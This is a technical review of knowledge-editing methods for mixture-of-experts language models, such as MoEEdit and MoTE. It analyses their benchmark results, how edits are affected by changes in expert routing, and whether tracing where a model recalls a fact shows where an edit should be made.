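Maksimov and colleagues call MoTE's loss of 0.9 to 4.2 points highly acceptable given its speed. Those figures match how far MoTE trails the rerun on CounterFact efficacy. It trails by more on generalization, by 3.9 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10.1 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

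The rerun on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B probably also understates MoEEdit. Maksimov and colleagues halved the number of passes for this model, which has twice as many experts, and in Gu and colleagues' own test, scores were still rising at that number of passes. Even so, both methods did poorly on the harder ZsRE test with the newest model. MoTE raised efficacy only from 44.3 to 58.4, and MoEEdit only to 61.4.

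Both papers report each score with a ± figure, such as 97.0 ± 0.17. For efficacy on CounterFact, this figure matches the standard deviation of a single outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.17 for an outcome that succeeds 97% of the time. The ± figures therefore can't be margins of error on the percentages. With 1,000 edits, the 95% interval around 97.0 is about ±1.1 points, so the 0.9-point gap in efficacy between the rerun and MoTE on Qwen3-30B-A3B could be chance.

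### Why the two MoEEdit runs differ

MoEEdit's two runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B have generalization scores of 94.1 and 86.5, a gap that chance can't explain. The runs match in almost every setting the papers mention, including the layers, the four passes, the penalty and the projector's threshold.

The two papers state that they use different models. Maksimov and colleagues name Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, while Gu and colleagues link to the version without the 2507 suffix. But the papers give identical scores, to the second decimal, for the unedited model and all four other baselines, which two versions of a model would be very unlikely to produce. The fine-tuning scores match even though Gu and colleagues describe fine-tuning layer 30 of Qwen3, and Maksimov and colleagues describe fine-tuning the last edited layer, layer 7. The later group almost certainly reused the earlier group's baseline scores and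 reran only MoEEdit.

The model version may still explain some of the gap on Qwen3, but it can't explain the even larger gap on GPT-OSS-20B, where efficacy on ZsRE was 81.7 in the first run and 68.4 in the rerun. For that model, the known difference is that Gu and colleagues edited only layer 5, while Maksimov and colleagues edited layers 3 to 5. If both gaps have a single cause, it must be something else, perhaps which 1,000 facts each group used or details of the code, such as how they scaled the keys before applying the threshold.

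The rerun is the better basis for comparing MoEEdit with MoTE because both methods used the same target outputs in it. Comparing MoTE with fine-tuning or UnKE is less reliable if those scores come from another version of the model.

### The weak result on GPT-OSS-20B

In Gu and colleagues' experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit succeeded on 95.9% of the edited CounterFact prompts but only 44.1% of the rewordings. Plain fine-tuning succeeded on 58.4% of the rewordings, about 14 points more, though Gu and colleagues describe its generalization as only slightly higher.

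But fine-tuning is not the better editor, because it succeeds on rewordings partly by making the new object more probable everywhere, including on prompts about neighbours. The table compares the two rates. FT-L limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights, and AdaLoRA trains small low-rank additions in every layer.

| Method on GPT-OSS-20B | New object wins on rewordings (%) | New object wins on neighbours (%) | Difference |
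|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 15.5 | −0.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 44.3 | 14.1 |
| FT-L | 43.1 | 40.2 | 2.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 55.0 | 56.4 | −1.4 |
| UnKE | 44.4 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| MoEEdit | 44.1 | 18.9 | 25.2 |

By this rough measure, MoEEdit separates the edited fact from its neighbours best, and AdaLoRA doesn't separate them at all. But the same difference is 75 points for MoEEdit on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The different result on GPT-OSS-20B is still unexplained, and the cause could be the model or the settings used on it.

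Editing only one layer may not be the problem, since the rerun edited three and did worse. The depth of the edit may matter more. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned layer 0 of this model, where the vector at a token depends less on the words before it than in layer 5. CounterFact's rewordings put unrelated text in front of the subject, so an edit in layer 0 might survive them better for that reason alone.

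The ZsRE scores fit this idea. In the record about Watts Humphrey, the two wordings are identical up to the end of the name, so the routing at that point is the same for an edit in both. MoEEdit's generalization score on ZsRE was 68.4, well above every baseline. However, some ZsRE rewordings change the opening, and the two datasets score success differently. Running MoEEdit on an earlier layer of GPT-OSS-20B would be an easy way to test the idea.

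### Weak baselines and partial timings

Gu and colleagues write that MoEEdit decisively outperforms dense-model editors adapted to mixture-of-experts models, but they did not test ROME or MEMIT. Comparing MoEEdit with an even simpler method, a rank-one edit to the expert with the highest gate weight, would show how much the joint objective and the repeated passes add.

Some of the baselines also look broken, so beating them is weak evidence for MoEEdit. On ZsRE, the unedited Qwen3-30B-A3B has an efficacy of 41.3. Three of the four methods lowered it: fine-tuning to 6.4, AdaLoRA to 3.7 and UnKE to 31.4.

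The same methods did much better in the experiments for *EngramEdit*, which used a different model. ZsRE efficacy was 76.7 for fine-tuning, 70.9 for AdaLoRA and 86.9 for UnKE, compared with 85.1 for MoEEdit. On CounterFact, MoEEdit's efficacy was still high at 99.1, but its generalization was 67.1, and specificity fell from 86.8 before editing to 63.5. The width of the confidence intervals implies about 2,000 edits, twice as many as in the other two papers, which may account for part of the drop.

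ZsRE's edit specificity, already a weak test on dense models, also gives odd results on mixture-of-experts models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it rose from 28.0 before editing to 37.1 after MoTE, although editing shouldn't improve a measure of side effects. Perhaps the edits make the model more likely to give short, direct answers to any question.

The timings from Maksimov and colleagues also exclude the search for target outputs, which takes 25 or 50 gradient steps per fact with either method. If this search took one second per fact, 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B would take 1,477 seconds with MoEEdit and 1,077 with MoTE, so MoTE would be 1.4 times as fast rather than six times. MoEEdit's own solver takes only 105 seconds to solve a single layer, so about 93% of the time MoTE saves comes from reuse.

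### No tests of general ability

Neither paper tests whether the edited models can still solve mathematics problems, write code or answer examination questions. Their specificity tests cover only neighbouring facts and unrelated trivia.

Results on dense models suggest that this is a serious omission. *Moir* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3-8B after 2,000 MEMIT edits, computed with either a covariance from Wikipedia or the paper's own alternative. The alternative raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 0.439 to 0.615 and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 0.787 to 0.847, but it lowered efficacy from 0.912 to 0.870 and edit specificity from 0.456 to 0.415. Someone who looked only at the editing scores would therefore have chosen the Wikipedia covariance, despite its lower scores in programming and mathematics.

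The closest thing to such a test of MoEEdit is the fluency score in *EngramEdit*, which falls when the edited model's text becomes repetitive. The score was 544.0 before editing, 544.7 after MoEEdit and 505.1 after fine-tuning. MoEEdit therefore doesn't seem to ruin ordinary text, but fluent text can still contain wrong arithmetic.

### Editors that leave the experts alone

MEMoE and LEMoE store edits in new experts attached to a model and leave the original weights unchanged, so despite their names, they do a different task from editing a mixture-of-experts model. According to Gu and colleagues, the model underneath LEMoE is typically dense, and LEMoE tries to keep routing consistent among the experts it adds. *Serial Lifelong Editing via Mixture of Knowledge Experts* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for facts that change several times, where the old and new versions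 can conflict. None of these methods has to handle facts already spread across a model's own experts.

No new editor of a model's own experts seems to have appeared since MoTE. *EngramEdit*, from October 2026, instead edits a memory that some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, have alongside their other layers. The model looks up a learned vector in this memory for each short sequence of tokens, such as "of Alex". The lookup depends only on the tokens, so the router doesn't affect which vectors the model retrieves.

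The editor has the model reword each fact several ways. It then finds one change to the memory's output that makes the new object probable in all the wordings. To divide this change among the stored vectors, it solves a regularised least-squares problem. The problem has the same form as MoEEdit's, but contains a record of which sequences each wording uses instead of gate weights and keys. Short and frequent sequences carry a heavier penalty because many unrelated texts use them.

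On CounterFact, this gave an efficacy of 99.5, a generalization of 97.0 and an edit specificity of 85.2. In the same comparison, fine-tuning the memory only at the subject also gave an edit specificity of 85.2, but its generalization was 59.1, lower than MoEEdit's. Editing the memory instead of the experts therefore seems to protect the neighbours, while the high generalization comes from the rest of the procedure, very likely including the extra wordings. Gu and colleagues don't describe using extra wordings for MoEEdit, and the comparison would be fairer if it were given the same ones.

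## Do edits fail when routing changes?

Gu and colleagues describe routing-induced instability as a central obstacle to editing mixture-of-experts models. Routing could make an edit fail in two ways. The router might not send a new prompt to the experts that contain the edit, so the model gives its old answer. Or the edit might change the vectors that reach later layers, whose routers then choose different experts. This second effect, called a routing shift, could spoil the edited answer or unrelated ones. So far, researchers have measured only the routing shift, and edits often succeed even when the shift is large.

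### Prompts that open with the same subject

Editing methods usually write a fact at the subject's last token, so a prompt can miss the edited experts only if the router chooses different experts at that token. Text after the subject can't change that choice, because these models use causal attention, which prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones.

Prompts that open with "Bing Videos" must have identical scores, gate weights and keys at the end of the name, whatever follows, because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. This is true at the first layer, where the incoming vector depends only on the token at its own position. It remains true at every later layer because attention combines vectors only from the current and earlier positions, and the router and experts use only the vector at the current position.

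The argument assumes that the router handles each token separately, as in the formula Gu and colleagues use. If a system limits how many tokens an expert accepts, other tokens could affect which experts process a given token. The argument also assumes that the tokenizer splits the subject's name into the same tokens in each prompt.

The same argument applies to the edited model. After the edit, the vector at the end of "Bing Videos" is the same in all these prompts. If the model still gives the old answer to one of them, the cause must be how later tokens use that vector, which can go wrong in a dense model too. The edit is also just as active for questions whose answers the editor wanted to leave alone, such as when Bing Videos started.

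Different text before the subject can change the route. Using another name for the subject or another language can also change it, but this changes the tokens and therefore the keys too, so an edit might fail even in a dense model.

CounterFact's rewordings change the text before the subject, but only some of ZsRE's do. In one ZsRE record, "Which family does Ramalinaceae belong to?" becomes "What family are Ramalinaceae?", so the model could route the end of the name differently.

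### How much earlier text changes the route

We found no published measurements of routing for paraphrases of factual prompts. The closest study, *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), compares 851 programs that a model wrote from the same beginning. Where two programs contained the same token, the researchers divided the number of experts chosen in both cases by the number chosen in either. This overlap was about 0.8 in the first layer and 0.6 in the middle layers, compared with 0.016 for random choices.

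The random figure is the value expected for a layer that activates 8 of 256 experts. In such a layer, an overlap of 0.8 means that about seven of the eight active experts are the same, and 0.6 means that six are.

A change of this size would weaken a joint edit without disabling it. In the earlier illustration with realistic gate weights, the leading expert carried 38% of the edit and each of the other seven carried about 9%. Losing two of those seven would leave about 82% of the edit, if the remaining keys and gate weights stayed the same. This estimate is rough because code is very different from a short factual prompt.

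Other studies examine routing when a word's meaning changes. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-R1, the chosen experts overlapped less when the word had different senses, especially in the intermediate layers. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports the low overlap for "bank" described earlier. A paraphrase keeps the subject's meaning, so the overlap should be higher than in these cases, though the studies don't show by how much.

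Changing the language can have a much larger effect on routing. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.74 between the experts used for Spanish and French, but only 0.24 for English and Chinese.

### How many rewordings could miss the edit

CounterFact scores put an upper limit on how often rewordings miss every edited expert. Before any editing, Qwen3-30B-A3B already gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 15.1% of rewordings. If prompts that miss every edited expert behave as they did before the edit, about 85% of them should fail. MoEEdit failed on 5.9% of rewordings in Gu and colleagues' run and 13.5% in Maksimov and colleagues' rerun. Therefore, at most about 7% of rewordings in the first run, or 16% in the second, could have missed every edited expert.

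The true figures are probably lower, because edits also fail for other reasons. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a dense model with no router, the edits failed on 3.6% of reworded prompts. But the team made one edit at a time, so this rate is only roughly comparable to the rate after 1,000 accumulated edits.

On GPT-OSS-20B, the limit is too high to be informative. MoEEdit failed on 56% of rewordings in the first run and 61% in the rerun, so up to 66% and 72%, respectively, could have missed the edit. Missed experts might explain this weak generalization. They might also explain why MoEEdit does better on Qwen3, where it edits five layers and a rewording would have to miss the edit in all of them. But on GPT-OSS-20B, generalization was lower in the rerun, which edited three layers, than in the first run, which edited one.

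We found no study that records which edited experts run when a prompt is reworded and compares the cases where the edit holds with those where it fails. The closest is *MEMoE* (2024), which studies experts added to store edits rather than the model's original experts. It measured how consistently prompts that need the same knowledge reach the same added expert, and found that edits generalised better when this consistency was higher. But consistency and generalisation both rose as the edits were drawn from fewer categories of knowledge, so the narrower range of topics could explain both increases.

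There is somewhat better evidence that routing can cause a model to fail on some wordings of a fact it learned in training. Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that had larger gate weights in the English wordings that a model answered correctly, and removing those experts eliminated some of the correct answers.

### From a changed input to changed gate weights

The second possible failure starts with the edit itself. Let $u$ be the vector that enters a later layer's router, and let $\delta u$ be the change that the edit causes in it. Expert $n$'s score is $s_n = u \cdot e_n$, so it changes by

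$$\delta s_n = \delta u \cdot e_n$$

If $\delta u$ is perpendicular to every expert embedding $e_n$, it leaves that layer's routing unchanged, however large it is.

To find the new gate weights, Gu and colleagues treat them as a softmax over all the experts and leave out the top-$k$ selection. The derivative of $g_n$ with respect to $s_j$ is $g_n(1 - g_n)$ if $j = n$ and $-g_n g_j$ otherwise. For small changes, this gives

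$$\delta g_n \approx g_n\Big(\delta s_n - \sum_j g_j\,\delta s_j\Big)$$

An expert's gate weight increases when its score rises by more than the weighted average rise across experts. If every score rises by the same amount, the gate weights stay the same.

The softmax always shrinks changes in the scores, because the matrix of its derivatives has no eigenvalue above one half. Gu and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it can amplify them. A large routing shift needs either a large $\delta u$ or expert embeddings that turn a small $\delta u$ into large score changes.

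The formula also doesn't account for the abrupt effect of top-$k$ selection. In the invented layer from the beginning, the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the router picks two experts. Suppose an edit lowers the second score by 0.3 and raises the third by 0.3. A softmax over all four experts gives expert 2 a weight of 22%, and the formula predicts a loss of about 6 percentage points. But the third score is now higher than the second, so the router replaces expert 2 with expert 3, and expert 2's gate weight after top-$k$ selection drops from 27% to zero.

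### Routing similarity after 1,000 edits

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, none deeper than layer 7, and compared the experts chosen in layers 11 to 40 before and after the edits. They scored routing similarity from 0 to 100, using the same ratio of shared experts to all chosen experts as the study of code.

If the router keeps $m$ of eight experts, the similarity is $m/(16-m)$, so a similarity of 45% means it keeps about five. The expert counts in the table are approximate because they are converted from average similarities. Each range covers edited and untouched prompts in three groups of layers. The last column lists efficacy, generalization and edit specificity on CounterFact.

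| Editor | Routing similarity | Experts kept, out of 8 | Edit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 87–90 | 7.4–7.6 | 99.3, 94.1, 81.0 |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73–74 | 6.7–6.8 | not reported |
| MoTE | 60–74 | 6.0–6.8 | 97.0, 82.6, 79.6 |
| FT-L | 47–54 | 5.1–5.6 | 82.4, 22.8, 71.5 |
| UnKE | 42–52 | 4.7–5.5 | 89.3, 82.9, 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 24–31 | 3.1–3.8 | 80.7, 64.0, 41.4 |
| AdaLoRA | 16–27 | 2.3–3.4 | 51.9, 49.8, 48.1 |

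Maksimov and colleagues report the figures for MoTE. Their other routing figures for Qwen3 are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, so they don't count as an independent replication.

On GPT-OSS-20B, Maksimov and colleagues report routing similarities of 76 to 81 for MoEEdit, 69 to 75 for MoTE and 53 to 61 for UnKE, which keeps about three of the four experts active per token. Their figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are one to three points higher for every method and group of layers. Such a close match is surprising because Qwen3.6 has eight times as many experts per layer, so its figures are a weak basis for any conclusion.

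Removing the projection from MoEEdit lowered routing similarity on Qwen3 by an average of 14.8 points for edited prompts and 15.2 for untouched ones. The average divergence between the gate weights before and after editing, which is zero if they are identical, rose from 0.02 to 0.083. The projection therefore reduces routing shift, but it accounts for less than half of MoEEdit's 38-point lead over FT-L and 41-point lead over UnKE on edited prompts. The rest must come from other features of the method, perhaps from dividing each edit among several experts and layers.

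Gu and colleagues argue that the remaining shift hardly matters, because small disturbances mostly swap experts with low gate weights. A divergence of 0.02 is not enough to show this, since replacing an expert with 27% of the gate weight in the invented layer produced a divergence of only 0.016 between the softmax distributions over all four experts. The argument is more plausible for Qwen3, where each token uses eight experts and the lowest-weighted one usually contributes much less.

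With MoEEdit, routing changed almost as much for untouched prompts as for edited ones. Their routing similarity scores differ by at most 0.4 points in any group of layers. A fact's own edit therefore seems to add little to the shift on its prompt, and most of the shift probably comes from small side effects of the other 999 edits. But Gu and colleagues don't say at which tokens they measured routing, and an average over whole prompts could hide a larger change at the subject.

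### Do edits with more routing shift fail more often?

The best editor in the table has the smallest routing shift and the worst has the largest, but this doesn't show that routing shift makes edits fail. A crude edit changes the residual stream a great deal, which can spoil answers directly as well as change the routing, so the same pattern would appear even if the routing shift were harmless. GPT-J, a dense model with no routers, suffered severe damage after 10,000 ROME edits.

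UnKE edits often succeed despite a large shift in routing. They changed about three of the eight experts per token in layer after layer, yet 89.3% of them worked on the original prompt, and they worked on 82.9% of rewordings. Gu and colleagues restricted UnKE to layer 7 when measuring both routing and success, so the two sets of results are for the same kind of edit.

MoTE's routing similarity is no better than that of MoEEdit without projection, and it is considerably worse in some layers. Its efficacy is still within a point of MoEEdit's in the rerun, but its generalization and edit specificity are each about four points lower. The extra routing shift could have caused these small losses, but so could MoTE's reuse of one layer's solution.

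Edits with similar routing shifts can also differ in their side effects. On Qwen3, FT-L and UnKE have similar routing similarity, but edit specificity is 71.5 for FT-L and 48.2 for UnKE. On GPT-OSS-20B, their routing similarity is again close, but UnKE has the higher specificity, at 73.9 compared with 59.8 for FT-L. Something other than the number of changed experts must explain at least part of these differences.

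The comparison with FT-L is flawed because Gu and colleagues list layer 30 as the fine-tuned layer for the Qwen3 scores but fine-tuned layer 7 to measure routing. However, this mismatch makes it harder to attribute the scores to routing changes. An edit to layer 30 can't change routing in that layer or any earlier one, so in the model that had an edit specificity of 41.4 after plain fine-tuning, routing could have changed only in the last 17 layers, which are less than half of the total.

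These comparisons show that a large routing shift doesn't necessarily ruin an edit, though it may still do some harm. UnKE's edit specificity is 36 points below the unedited model's, and routing might have caused some of that loss. Testing this would require running the edited model while forcing later layers to use their original experts. We found no published experiment of this kind.

The projection experiments don't show whether routing changes make edits fail either. Without the projector, Gu and colleagues reported only routing similarity for MoEEdit, and Maksimov and colleagues reported only edit scores for MoTE, which fell to chance level. Those scores may have fallen for reasons other than routing, because the projector also protects the layer's output directly. With the projector, MoTE's scores were high at a routing similarity that MoEEdit reached without one.

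### Prompts outside the projector's sample

Gu and colleagues' argument is sound for prompts in the sample used to build the projector, apart from small errors caused by the threshold. If the projected key is zero in every expert, the edited layer's output is unchanged, so every later router receives the same input as before. The projected key must be zero at every token in the prompt, because attention can carry a change from an unprotected token to a protected one.

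This guarantee does not extend to other prompts. The change in expert $n$'s output is $\hat{\Delta}_n P_n k$, so its size depends on the part of the new key $k$ that lies outside the protected directions, and even a tiny part can matter. In the earlier example, an edit to a subject with the key (1, 0.1) can act only through the 0.1, because the projector protects the first axis. Another prompt with the key (1, 0.05) then receives half the edited prompt's change, although 99.75% of its key's squared length lies along the protected axis.

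Editing a subject whose key lies mostly in protected directions is therefore likely to affect related subjects too. Those side effects could change routing in later layers, just as any other change in the routers' input could.

In practice, the projector protects routing well beyond what the algebra guarantees. The untouched prompts in the routing test were CounterFact records left over after the edits, and Gu and colleagues don't say that any of them were in the projector's sample. Routing similarity on these prompts was 87 to 90 with the projector and about 73 without it, probably because their keys were close enough to those in the sample to benefit. Prompts in another language or a specialised field might benefit less, but neither group tested any.

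### Would other experts do as well?

The effect of a routing shift also depends on whether the replacement experts are worse. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this on unedited models. They took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They ran one layer with each set in turn, recalculated the gate weights, and measured the probability of the next token in the solution.

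They sorted the tokens by their average probability over the alternative sets. The table shows how many percentage points more probable the next token was with the best of the 33 sets than with the router's own choice.

| Average probability of the next token | Share of tokens | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 73–79% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50–90% | 14–19% | 8.5 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
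| Up to 50% | 7–9% | 11.4 | 12.8 | 20.4 |

For about three-quarters of tokens, even the best alternative set of experts made almost no difference. For the most uncertain tokens, the choice of experts mattered a lot, and the router chose poorly. In the last layer, the router's set was the best of the 33 for only 0.8% of these tokens, compared with 3% by chance. The last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE showed the same pattern, with gains of 12 to 25 points on the most uncertain tokens.

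These gains overstate the likely effect of a routing shift, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best set of experts after seeing the result. An edit doesn't select experts this way, so the average alternative is a fairer comparison. In the last layer, the probability under the router's own choice was close to the average over the alternatives for both easy and hard tokens. Swapping some experts for other high-scoring ones would therefore do little harm on average, although it could help or hurt a particular uncertain token.

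This could explain how UnKE's edits survive so much routing shift. If an edit makes the new object far more probable than the old one, routing to a few different experts in later layers shouldn't reverse the order, though it might if the two are almost equally probable. The same should be true of unedited facts, so those whose correct object is only slightly more probable than the alternatives would be the most vulnerable.

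The evidence doesn't quite match the situation after an edit. Yoon and colleagues changed one layer at one token, while UnKE changes about three experts in each of at least 30 layers. Yoon and colleagues leave open whether changes in several layers add up or cancel. Their tokens also come mostly from mathematical reasoning, although a test on graduate-level science questions gave similar results.

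*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) offers a possible reason why experts can often replace each other. In six models, the outputs of experts that were candidates for the same token varied in overlapping directions. The experts weren't exact copies, though, because the lower-ranked ones could still add something useful. The next expert in the ranking is probably a partial substitute for the one it replaces.

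When routing changes, an expert that substitutes well for the original is an advantage in later layers but a problem in the edited layer. If rewording the prompt makes the router replace an edited expert with another that also supports the old fact, the model may give the old answer.

### When one failure leads to the other

The strongest claims that routing shift causes failure come from research on unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. *SEUF* (2024) reports that during unlearning, routers gradually stop selecting the experts that hold the targeted knowledge and select others instead, even when the routers are frozen. Training then modifies these other experts, and *SEUF* attributes most of the model's loss of general ability to this. The targeted knowledge can survive in the experts that the router no longer selects. *GRIP* (2026) describes a similar problem when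 training changes the routers themselves.

An edit could succeed in the same superficial way, by steering later layers away from the experts that supply "Microsoft". The model may then output "Google" even though the old fact is intact, and a reworded prompt that reaches those experts could bring "Microsoft" back. Some routing shift on edited prompts might therefore improve efficacy but reduce generalization.

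MoEEdit avoids part of the problem described in *SEUF* because it records the active experts before it solves for an edit, rather than following the routers during a long training run. But it edits in batches and over several layers. If an edit from the twentieth batch changes the output of layer 3, the router in layer 7 could skip an expert that contains a fact from the first batch, and the model would then miss that earlier edit.

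Edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B seem to rarely fail because of routing changes. MoEEdit's efficacy was 99.3 after 1,000 edits in 20 batches, which would be unlikely if later batches had often diverted earlier facts from their experts. Such failures might be more common with MoTE, which shifts routing more and edits several layers. Maksimov and colleagues report only average scores, so we can't tell whether the first batches scored lower than the last.

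## Does finding where a fact is recalled tell an editor where to write?

Experiments on dense models contradict the assumption that the best place to edit an individual fact is where the model recalls it. Editors of dense models usually rely on this assumption when they trace where facts are recalled and rewrite the weights there. Nobody seems to have tested it for individual experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit's edits succeed near the start of the model, whereas expert-level tracing pointed to a layer near the end.

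### Tracing and editing the same facts in GPT-J

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that the dense model GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they patched clean feed-forward outputs into a noised run, five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the share of the lost probability that returned. They then used ROME to insert the false object at each of nine layers in turn, and scored each edit by

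$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false object. An edit that raises it from 2% to 98% scores 0.98.

If the place where a fact is recalled mattered for editing, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects. In a regression, layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits did slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13).

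The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. It writes at the subject's last token, and no attention follows the last layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt. So most of the variance is probably between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

The same paper provides a better test by adding MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and by trying to erase or strengthen the true object as well as insert a false one. The layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model produce the true object from a noised prompt, which is also what patching does. The main result held for GPT-2 XL, for ZsRE and for scores on paraphrases and neighbours.

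Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They tested models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they compared whole layers, not parts of a layer.

### Later tests

Later work on editing has mostly accepted this result. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up on more models, where the choice of layer again predicted success better than tracing did. The paper proposes using the gradients for the old and new answers to choose the layer, instead of tracing.

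Tracing may also place the same fact in different layers when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". For the Space Needle, two similar prompts gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but an editor who followed the tracing results would edit a different layer for each prompt.

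Tracing effects and edit success sometimes agree better when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effects had declined. Two other localization methods each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream, so unreliable tracing is an unlikely explanation for the low figure.

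*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also reports better edits at layers and words with larger average effects. This is compatible with the GPT-J result, because average effects may help an editor choose one good layer for a whole model even if tracing each fact adds nothing to that choice.

However, the gain from tracing over a crude choice of layers can be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma3. The traced layers scored less than half a point higher on each of the three basic editing measures. They did better on a finer test of generalization (75.0 against 70.9) but worse on a finer test of side effects (17.4 against 19.8).

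The results for unlearning conflict more directly. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes controlled experiments in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly chosen parameters. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which tests a multimodal model, the choice of layer mattered a great deal. Updating the feed-forward layers with the largest tracing effects removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest. Updating random layers, or those with the smallest effects, removed the target only by destroying other knowledge. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, but updating it removed almost nothing, so a large tracing effect wasn't enough to make a component a good target.

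All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where a trained model keeps a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against another shows only whether they agree. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting new knowledge into parameters they choose. In one such experiment, reported in *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers could identify the chosen location accurately but could not use it to predict which intervention would work better. Knowledge acquired in ordinary training may behave differently, but this is the clearest evidence that even a correct location can be a poor guide to choosing an intervention.

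### Overriding an answer without rewriting it

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They present this as a surprising hypothesis, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

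The residual stream makes overriding possible, since every layer adds to the same running vector. Suppose that a middle layer supplies "Microsoft" for Bing Videos, and an editor wants "Google". The edit could succeed in at least three ways:

- **Rewriting:** the edit changes the matrix that returned "Microsoft", so that it returns "Google" for the same key.
- **Diverting:** an edit to an earlier layer makes the vector at "Videos" resemble that of a Google product. The middle layer receives a different key and returns "Google", although its weights haven't changed.
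- **Outvoting:** the middle layer still adds 4 logits to Microsoft's lead, but the edited layer adds 10 to Google's side, so Google wins by 6.

All three would count as a success on the edited prompt. ROME's search for a target value doesn't distinguish them, because it accepts any output that makes the new object probable. An edit to a layer after the place of recall can also work by outweighing the original fact, as long as enough layers remain to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

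The difference matters when the old fact has to disappear. Diverting and outvoting leave it intact, as does an edit that succeeds by changing later routing, so it could resurface. This may be tolerable for an ordinary update, but not when removing private or dangerous information.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) offers indirect evidence that edits act as shortcuts. It compares edits made with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" to edits made with the positive version. The models' outputs were much the same whether the edit or the test question contained "is" or "is not". An editor that writes at the subject's last token would be prone to this, because "not" comes after the name and can't affect the key there. The edit then ties the name to "English" regardless of the rest of the sentence. This looks more like an override than a revised belief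 about her language, but unedited models can also handle negation badly.

### The layers used in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, so layer numbers need checking before they are compared. The original MEMIT paper lists the method's layers in GPT-J as 3 to 8, while Hase and colleagues, who count from one, list them as 4 to 9. Gu and colleagues mention a "layer 0", so their layers 3 to 7 are the fourth to the eighth. Lu and colleagues don't say where they start, so their layer 44 could be the 44th or the 45th.

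Bandarkar and colleagues list the range for their cross-lingual method, XICI, as "layers 6-42". This matches their exclusion of six layers at each end only if they count from zero and exclude layer 42 itself. Layer 44 is outside the range whichever convention they use.

| | MoEEdit | XICI | Expert-level tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Original release | Instruct-2507 | Base |
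| Layers, counting from one | 4th to 8th (edited) | 7th to 42nd (searched) | 44th or 45th (selected from all 48) |
| Tokens used to choose experts | Where the edit applies | Whole question and answer | End of the prompt |
| Experts chosen | All those active for the edited facts | Those with larger gate weights when the answer is correct | The one with the highest average rescue among frequently active experts |

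Only two of the five layers that MoEEdit edits are in the range that XICI searched. If the experts that XICI identifies for a question were spread evenly over that range, only about one would be in those two layers. Yet almost all of MoEEdit's CounterFact edits succeeded on the edited prompts. The comparison is indirect because the facts and model versions differ, but an editor evidently can succeed on the edited prompts without changing most of the experts that support recall.

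Instruction tuning could also shift the location. *Moir* reports that the tracing peak in a dense Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. A similar shift would complicate precise comparisons between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it would be much smaller than the gap of more than 30 layers between MoEEdit's edits and layer 44.

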